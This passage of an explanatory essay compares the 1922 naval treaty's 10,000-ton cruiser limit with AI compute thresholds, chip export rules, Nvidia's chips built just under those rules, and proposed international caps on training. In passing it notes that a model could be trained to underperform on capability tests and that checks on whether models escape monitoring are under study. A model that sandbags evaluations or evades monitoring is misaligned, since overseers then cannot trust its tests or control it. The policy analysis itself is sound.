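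Hall's description goes a little too far for cruisers. *Brooklyn*, which entered service in 1937, was about 2,700 tons heavier than an *Omaha* finished in 1924 and carried fifteen 6-inch guns in triple turrets. The description fits the 8-inch cruisers better, because they gained armour but their guns and tonnage hardly changed between the late 1920s and the mid-1930s.

What happened after the limits ended mostly supports him. The American *Baltimore* class was roughly 40 per cent heavier than *New Orleans*, and the *Des Moines* class was heavier still, but both kept to nine 8-inch guns. This suggests that the tonnage limit had been holding the US Navy down by the end, while the gun limit was close to what it wanted in a cruiser anyway. (The two *Alaska*-class ships, with 12-inch guns, are the exception.)

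Wartime needs and budgets explain some of this growth, but they can't explain Germany's *Admiral Hipper*, at about 14,000 tons, or the *Zara* class, since both were designed in peacetime. Governments that broke the limit exceeded it by 1,300 to 4,000 tons, which gives a rough idea of how much it restrained the others. Britain is the main counterexample, since it built nothing like *Baltimore* and its large wartime cruisers stayed close to the 8,000-ton limit of 1936.

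Hall also suggests that navies that could not compete in size may have paid more attention to radar and sonar. If so, the limits redirected some technical change as well as slowing it. He regards aviation, radar and anti-submarine methods as the most important naval developments of the period, and the treaties did not restrict most of that work.

### When a limit becomes a target

Navies converged on the 10,000-ton limit under five conditions, in addition to its being close to what they already wanted.

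The penalty for exceeding the limit was sharp, so a navy gained almost nothing from a ship slightly over it unless it could hide the excess. Designers who wanted to go further therefore stopped at the same figure.

The navies were also rivals, and a cruiser's value depended on the ships it might have to fight. Hall's account of the 1930 totals shows that navies may stay below their limits when rivalry is weaker. For four years Britain and the United States kept their cruiser, destroyer and submarine fleets well below the totals they were allowed. They expected no early war, hoped for further cuts at the next conference, and saw an advantage in saving tonnage for newer ships. Japan, which felt more threatened, built up to its limits in every class. Britain and the United States began to rearm around 1934, when the threats to them had grown.

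Because cruisers took years to build, it was safer for a navy to assume that its rivals would build to the limit than to wait and see. *Brooklyn* took about two and a half years from keel-laying to service and *Mogami* nearly four, and a cruiser was supposed to last twenty. A navy that waited could be outclassed for years before it caught up.

The Washington Treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, so it did not force navies to choose between larger ships and more ships. When the London Treaty limited the total tonnage of light cruisers, Britain built the 5,200-ton *Arethusa* class, although the treaty allowed ships almost twice as large.

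Finally, the treaty left speed, armour, torpedoes and the number of guns unlimited. Designers could use every spare ton to make a ship fight better, which is why American officers regretted the 900 tons that *Pensacola* left unused. If the treaty had also limited each cruiser to six guns and 30 knots, a navy would have had less to gain from the last 2,000 tons below the limit.

Even when all five conditions held, a navy could choose to stay below the limit. Only Britain did so by moving to a smaller 8-inch cruiser, and it stopped after two ships.

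## 2022 to 2026: thresholds for AI and how companies responded

Laws on AI contain several numerical thresholds, but as of December 2026 none in the European Union or the United States forbids a company to train a model above a given size. Most require a company that crosses the threshold to test its model and file documents. That is a much milder consequence than the one for a 10,001-ton cruiser, which counted against its navy's battleship tonnage. The closest parallel to the 1922 limit is the United States' restriction on exports of powerful AI chips to China, which began in 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, has repeatedly made versions that fall just under the limits.

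### Why rules count operations

A common estimate of a language model's training compute (C, in operations) is:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens, or word fragments. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

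C = 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵

An outsider can check such a figure from the hardware. A cluster of 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 68 days to perform that many operations.

Regulators like to use training compute because a company knows the amount before training starts but can test a model's abilities only afterwards. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends using compute as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, whose results would help determine which safeguards it needed. The paper also advises regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

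Training methods keep improving, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Welding and aluminium also let designers fit more fighting power into a cruiser of a given tonnage, but their effect was much smaller, so tonnage became outdated more slowly as a measure of fighting power.

### Paperwork, licences and bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the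 power in August 2026 to fine developers who break them.

American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report larger training runs to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued that month, required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models above the threshold. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

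California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that, including later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must report critical incidents, and large developers must also publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of generating evidence for later policies, and says that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. All three states have now enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may go beyond disclosure. In November its governor announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

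| Rule | Operations | What crossing the line triggers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, testing, incident reports | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Licence to export model weights | Withdrawn before it applied |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force |
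| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California | Due to apply from January 2027 |

No federal threshold is in force, but a possible one is already disputed. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft safety bill by the AI company Anthropic, whose head of federal affairs confirmed that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The draft set its threshold at 10²⁵. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that that threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

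Forecasts support Sacks's point about growth. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. By contrast, they forecast that a relative threshold, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, likewise concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

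### Chips made to fit the export rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it would normally refuse one. The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. One was a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

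312 × 16 = 4,992

The other condition was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which was exactly the speed of the A100's links. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so slow links make a cluster less useful.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one figure. Within about a month it was offering the A800, an A100 with slower links. In 2023 it slowed the links on the newer H100 and called the result the H800.

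| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Covered by the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800's processing score was more than three times the rule's threshold, but the chip was still legal to sell. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication to make up for the slow links. V3, released in December 2024, was close to the best American models of the time.

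The Commerce Department revised the rule in October 2023, a year after issuing it. It dropped the condition on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. It also added lower lines for data-centre chips, using performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could have made up for weaker chips by packing many small, efficient ones together. A chip below 4,800 now needed at least a notice to the government, which could block the sale, in either of these cases:

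- a score of 2,400 or more, with a density of at least 1.6
- a score of 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2

These changes ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with three new data-centre chips, each just below one of the new lines:

| Chip | Processing score | Density | The line it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
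| L2 | 1,544 | About 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

The H20 was 1.3 per cent below its threshold, the L20 2 per cent and the L2 3.5 per cent. Nvidia also made the RTX 4090 D, a version of its best gaming card that scored about 4,700, because gaming cards needed a licence only at 4,800 or above. The chips bunch near their thresholds with far less scatter than the treaty cruisers' true weights did. A chip designer can switch off part of a finished chip and measure the result exactly, while a naval architect had to guess a ship's weight years ahead.

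Nvidia also used everything that the revised rule left unlimited. The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed, but its links again ran at the full 900 gigabytes a second. It had more memory than the H100 and could read it faster, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers users. Treaty-cruiser designers had done much the same with torpedoes and exempt fuel.

The government then changed course several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, which stopped sales. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how it promised three months later to allow them again. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip with about the same processing score as the H100. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would judge each application separately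 for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It also limited exports of each chip to half the volume sold to American customers, so the rule now had a quantitative limit as well as qualitative ones.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Few had arrived even though Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

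On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China. Under the arrangement for these sales, the chips had passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A company director attributed the decision to changes in Nvidia's market caused by national security, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. The US government has not banned sales of these older chips, and the Treasury Secretary said a few days later that they needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

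The government did close a different gap that week. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot explains in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A new rule treats remote access to large numbers of these chips as an export. Companies must get a licence or cut off access by 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the chip research firm of that name. The 90-day deadline counts from 19 November, although Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) was already reporting the rule on the 17th. The research firm estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China anyway. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 with its share of servers and cooling, that would be about a million chips.

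Chip designers do build to a limit when exceeding it would lose them a market. But Nvidia already made stronger chips and reduced their performance to comply, so the limit held its products back. It did not build up to the limit, as Japan did when it moved from 7,100-ton cruisers to 10,000-ton ones. Nvidia also wanted to sell as much as the law allowed, not to arm itself against a rival bound by the same rule.

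The Commerce Department rewrote its rule after one year, whereas the treaty powers took eight to add limits on total cruiser tonnage. A single government can revise a rule without anyone else's consent, but it can also reverse itself within months.

### Looking for bunching among AI models

If companies avoided the thresholds for models, unusually many models should fall just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations and unusually few just over. Public data can't show this yet, because most leading developers do not publish their training compute. Outsiders such as Epoch AI have to estimate it from what they know about chips, costs and model size. Bunching would be visible only if these estimates were accurate to within perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and they are often much further off.

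For example, Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of this kind on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. When Anthropic published new information in December 2026, he began working from a figure about a quarter as large (comment in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*). An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

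Companies also have little to gain by staying under the threshold. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Writing a safety framework costs very little by comparison. A threshold could matter more to a mid-sized company near the EU's lower one, because testing and legal advice would take up a larger share of its budget.

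### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with considerably fewer. Some of them were the most capable models available when they were released. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms, meaning better training methods that get more ability out of the same computation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports the further argument that compute alone is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

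The company later clarified, in a statement backslashN cites, that the figure includes training after a model's initial pretraining. California also counts that training, so most of the year's Claude models apparently fell outside the state's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may have met it, since Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for them to have used more compute.

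The disclosure does not show that Anthropic limited its models to stay under a legal threshold. The models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations, so they are not clustered just below that figure. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to prefer efficient models, since smaller ones cost less to run. It is not short of computing power. It spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

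The company's own draft bill is further evidence against avoidance, because it would have set the federal threshold at 10²⁵, ten times lower. A company staying below 10²⁶ to avoid regulation would have had little reason to propose that. One could answer, as Sacks more or less does, that a low threshold burdens smaller rivals more. Better evidence of avoidance would be an internal plan that gave the threshold as a reason to stop a training run early, like the British and American design papers that mention the treaty weight.

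The disclosure does show that the 10²⁶ threshold is out of date. Four days earlier, Sacks had argued that leading models used roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If a company can build a leading model with a tenth of that, a rule written in 2023 to cover the most capable models misses some of them, even as the number of models above the threshold keeps growing.

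### Proposed caps on training

A few proposals would turn a threshold into a real maximum. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with three levels of control:

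| Operations in a training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Companies have already trained models that exceed this cap, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The 1922 conference, by contrast, set its cruiser limit high enough that no government had to cancel a ship.

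The draft also fills two gaps in the naval treaties. It provides for inspections and forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside monitored facilities. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 16 chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise models at the maximum size would keep improving. The coalition could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they accept that the political support for such an agreement does not yet exist.

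Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed much higher caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). No one would be allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The limit on running speed matters because a company can make a finished model more useful by letting it calculate for longer or running many copies at once. The training cap was higher than nearly every existing model had reached, so for a time companies could have grown towards it, much as navies in 1922 could build up to the 10,000-ton limit.

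### Caps on other measures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants a cap based on what training achieves. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and its perplexity measures how poorly it does so. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that companies agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Lower perplexity means a better model, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity. This would account for algorithmic progress in pretraining, because a model that predicted text too well would break the limit however little compute it had used.

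Like the navies in 1921, the companies would first need a common way to measure, in this case for perplexity. Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, so its models get lower perplexity per token, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Comparing the per-token figures directly would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could solve this with a shared set of test texts.

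They worry more about deliberate manipulation. For example, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to catch. They also expect unused algorithmic progress to accumulate while the cap holds and be available when it ends. They still think the cap would be worth having.

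Kaplan mainly objects that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, according to Radar Digital. A cap on pretraining alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do and whether they can escape monitoring with a measure of how much of the work on new systems AI is doing.

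Other proposals would limit the pace of AI development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies cut the share of their computing power that goes to making models more capable, from 66 per cent to 20 per cent in their example. Auditors would check logs of every chip's activity, and Dean and Larsen think the auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

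### Caps by design

A developer can also try to limit a system's abilities by design. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed this in *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (2023). They wanted systems that solve problems the way people do, through steps a person could follow, so that a system would be good at chess for roughly the reasons a human player is. Such a system would copy the logic of human reasoning without simulating a brain.

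Conjecture gave two main reasons for expecting this to be safer. First, people have much more experience managing human abilities and mistakes than managing any other kind. Second, if developers understood each step, they could say in advance what the system would be unable to do. With ordinary large models, Conjecture said, developers discover many abilities only through testing. It therefore planned to keep the part of the system that nobody understands as small as possible.

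The limit on what a cognitive emulation can do depends on how people use it as well as on how it reasons. A system that thinks like a person but runs a thousand times faster, or in a million copies, could do things no person can. The proposal also set no number an outsider could check, and a company that adopted it would limit only itself. In that respect, adopting it would be more like Britain's decision to build *York* and *Exeter* than like the Washington Treaty.

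## Would rivals build up to an AI capability cap?

Countries and companies behind the leaders would probably build up to a cap, but most of them are already moving toward that level. A cap can lead a developer to build something more capable only if the developer would otherwise have stopped below the limit, as Japan might have done with its 7,100-ton cruisers. The leading AI companies are already trying to build the most capable systems they can, so a legal maximum can hardly make them aim higher. A cap on AI is more likely to fail because it is too high to restrain anyone, or because better training methods let developers do more within it.

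Nobody seems to have published an analysis that applies the cruiser limit to AI, so the comparison is an inference from the naval history and from separate writing about AI caps. The closest work is Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which surveys treaties to consider how a cap on training compute might end. It includes the Washington treaty because that treaty set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist, but it deals mainly with how a signatory could leave. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 among many attempts to control industrial-age weapons. Maurer and Maurer's *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (2023) draws lessons from the Washington treaty for nuclear arsenals. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on AI, cites the Washington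 treaty only for its list of ships to scrap.

### What people expect a cap to do

A cap on AI capability could become a target because it would give the countries that are behind a fixed level to aim for. Without a cap, a government that spends heavily on AI may find that the leaders have moved on by the time it reaches their present level. Under a cap, it would know how good its systems must be to equal anyone's. An official asking for money could argue, as ministers did for 10,000-ton cruisers, that the powers had agreed on this standard. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so any cap China signed would probably be one it expected to reach. A middle-sized country that now rents American or Chinese models might also decide that it could afford one model of its own at the cap. The cruiser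 comparison fits that country best, because it would have aimed lower without a cap.

It could also count as success if rivals all built up to the cap. If systems at that level are safe, it matters much less how many countries have them, so long as nobody goes further. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) suggests a reason for stopping that navies never had. A superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals, while an overweight cruiser was mainly a danger to the enemy. Rivals who all believed this would have no reason to exceed the cap, and each would have less to fear from the others.

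But rivals would have to agree on where the danger starts, and Scher accepts that nobody knows. They would also have to agree that the danger outweighs the potential gains. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a large enough lead in AI might bring a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that expected such an advantage would see the cap as the last obstacle to gaining it.

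Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that limits on numbers and size do not suit AI. An inspector can count warships but cannot see whether an AI model is writing a legal brief or a fraudulent email. Countries compete in AI through chips, factories, electricity and skilled people, all of which they also need for ordinary business. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat while the law holds American companies to the treaty, and they argue that slowing everyone down helps whoever is behind.

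Lamberth and Scharre also compare AI to electricity, but note that governments have regulated particular uses of a general-purpose technology, such as submarines, without trying to limit the engines inside them. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a cap on all AI than to a cap on only the few largest training runs.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China the chips, which requires much the same knowledge of where the chips are as enforcing a cap would. They admit that the present export controls leak, citing a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Leaks would do more harm to a cap, because missing one large cluster may mean it prevents nothing, while an export ban that misses a tenth of the chips still slows a country down.

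Scher and colleagues think a cap can work, but only with inspections, controls on chips and research, and a way to revise the limits. The naval record supports much of this. Britain built small cruisers once the 1930 treaty limited total cruiser tonnage, and Italy and Japan exceeded a weight limit that nobody inspected. The record is less encouraging on revision, since the powers took eight years to add the limits on total tonnage, which lapsed six years later. A stronger regime also carries risks that a naval treaty did not. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which takes such limits seriously, warns that many international versions would concentrate power and centralise AI development.

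### Testing the naval conditions

A cruiser over the limit counted against its navy's battleship allowance, and every government knew this in advance. An AI treaty would have no such built-in penalty. Finke assumes that no country could switch off another's chips and that a violator would therefore mainly lose reputation. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the offending project. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a harsher idea called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that bids for dominance. Developers would cluster tightly below a cap only if they expected to be punished for exceeding it. If punishment required a political decision in each case, some would probably go slightly over the cap to see what happened.

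AI developers would move towards a cap even without rivalry, which is at least as strong among them as it was among navies. A cruiser was useful mainly against other ships, while a more capable model can earn money whatever competitors do. Britain and the United States stayed well below their 1930 treaty limits for four years because they did not expect a war soon, but an AI company that stayed well below a cap would give up sales.

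AI developers have less reason than navies did to assume the worst about their rivals, because they can build faster. A cruiser took two and a half to four years to build, so a navy had to guess what its rivals would have by then. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the quickest plans for a one-gigawatt centre allow 12 months. A developer that already has the chips can respond even sooner. It can therefore safely wait to see what a rival does, unless an early lead in AI lets the rival get too far ahead before the developer can respond.

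A cap on each model, with no limit on total computing power, would repeat the gap in the 1922 treaty. A company could train as many models as it liked at the cap and run millions of copies of each. A limit on total computing power would force it to choose between training larger models and serving more customers. That limit might also be easier to check than a ship's weight, because about three factories make the processors for nearly all AI chips, by Scher's estimate.

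One way to limit a total is to let companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen estimate that this limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. (In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.) They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to prepare a more durable agreement.

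The features an AI cap left unlimited would matter far more than torpedoes and speed did for cruisers. A cap on training compute would leave developers free to improve their algorithms, give a finished model better tools, and let it work longer on each problem. Daley notes that longer working time can add abilities without any new training. The best systems would therefore keep improving even if every company obeyed the cap.

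### Measuring ability instead of tons

Arms inspectors usually have something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument measures what an AI model can do.

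Pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, is the closest thing to a single number that developers can compute for any language model. A lower loss means better prediction. The table shows loss and a general index of ability for four OpenAI models. The figures come from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index of ability |
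|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. The gap in scores came mostly from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves.

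Testing finished models would more directly measure what a cap is meant to limit, but the result depends on the test conditions. A model may fail a task in one minute and solve it in an hour, or solve it only with the right software tools. The test would need a rule, similar to the one for standard displacement, that specifies how much time and which tools the model gets. A developer could still train a model to do badly on the test. Lamberth and Scharre add that a country could change the software after the inspectors left, which is much quicker than building another missile.

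Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models, because testing only products on sale could miss more capable ones. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model was markedly more capable than the best one on sale.

Governments have often avoided this kind of problem by limiting something easier to see. Lamberth and Scharre point out that several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because a rule against nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. For AI, governments could limit training compute instead of capability. Daley thinks compute is a defensible measure for now, since a large training run needs chips and power on an industrial scale and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

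Checking compliance with a cap would expose secrets, however. The records that prove a run stayed below the cap might also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better analysis of these records would help spies as well as inspectors. Daley expects governments to respond by releasing less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead rivals to demand more access.

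Some companies may accept more inspection than the navies did. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But inviting evaluators is a much smaller concession than the United States would make by admitting Chinese inspectors.

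### How a fixed compute limit drifts

Each year, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates the rate by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, and separating the gains due to extra compute from those due to better software. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year.

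If C is the cap in operations, r the yearly gain in efficiency and t the number of years since the cap began, a run at the cap is worth this much at the original efficiency:

C × rᵗ

For a cap of 10²⁶ operations, the two rates give:

| Years after the cap begins | Threefold progress | Sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
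| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

After three years, a legal model would be as good as one that would have needed 27 times the limit at the start, or 216 times at the faster rate. Cruisers improved much more slowly. The improvement from *Pensacola* to *New Orleans* was a thicker armor belt, whereas if cruisers had improved threefold a year, a 10,000-ton ship designed in 1924 would have matched a 90,000-ton ship designed in 1922.

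At the threefold rate, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold ability steady. After three years it would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Each cut would ban companies from training models of a size that was legal the year before, which would be much harder to negotiate than a single limit. On these figures, a fixed cap already rises in effect threefold or sixfold a year, even without the stepwise increases that Finke imagines governments making as AI becomes safer.

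The drift also weakens inspection. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Running steadily for a year, they could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, a five-hundredth of 10²⁶. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell threefold each year, that gap would close in a little over five and a half years. If it fell sixfold each year, the gap would close in about three and a half. A group with a few hundred thousand dollars of hardware could then secretly train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ operations today. This assumes that methods developed on huge clusters work as well on small ones, which may not be true.

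Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A government watching the average rate would have had little warning. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training because of such jumps, the steady yearly gains, and the chance that an entirely different method will need far less computing power. They call restricting research unfortunate but necessary.

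Other plans rely only on limiting computing power to prevent access to dangerous systems. backslashN worries about one of these, Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project proposes letting companies publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, clusters too small for inspectors to monitor may become dangerous sooner than the plan assumes.

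### Leaders and followers

A cap slows the leading country only when it is lower than the next system that country would have built. Until then, it can still encourage followers. Suppose the United States will reach the cap in 12 months and China is seven months behind, the gap Finke assumes. American companies work at full speed for a year and then stop, and Chinese companies catch up seven months later. Throughout that first year, the cap assures China of eventual parity, which would be a good reason for China to sign and perhaps to invest more.

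A cap below what both countries can already build would restrain both, much as the 8,000-ton limit in the earlier example shrank both navies' ships. Only countries further behind could then treat the cap as a target. But the leader would have to give up the most, and both would have to stop training models of a kind they already know how to make.

Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. On these estimates, a joint cap would be better than an American one, but the two countries would eventually have to bring in others.

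How fast a follower catches up depends on how it makes progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from (use as teachers for their own) and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. Dodge and Hochberg expect a slowdown to help China, but also say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones. If they are right about DeepSeek, the gap would close more slowly than they fear. Followers near the cap would have little left to copy, but they would also need little more progress to reach it.

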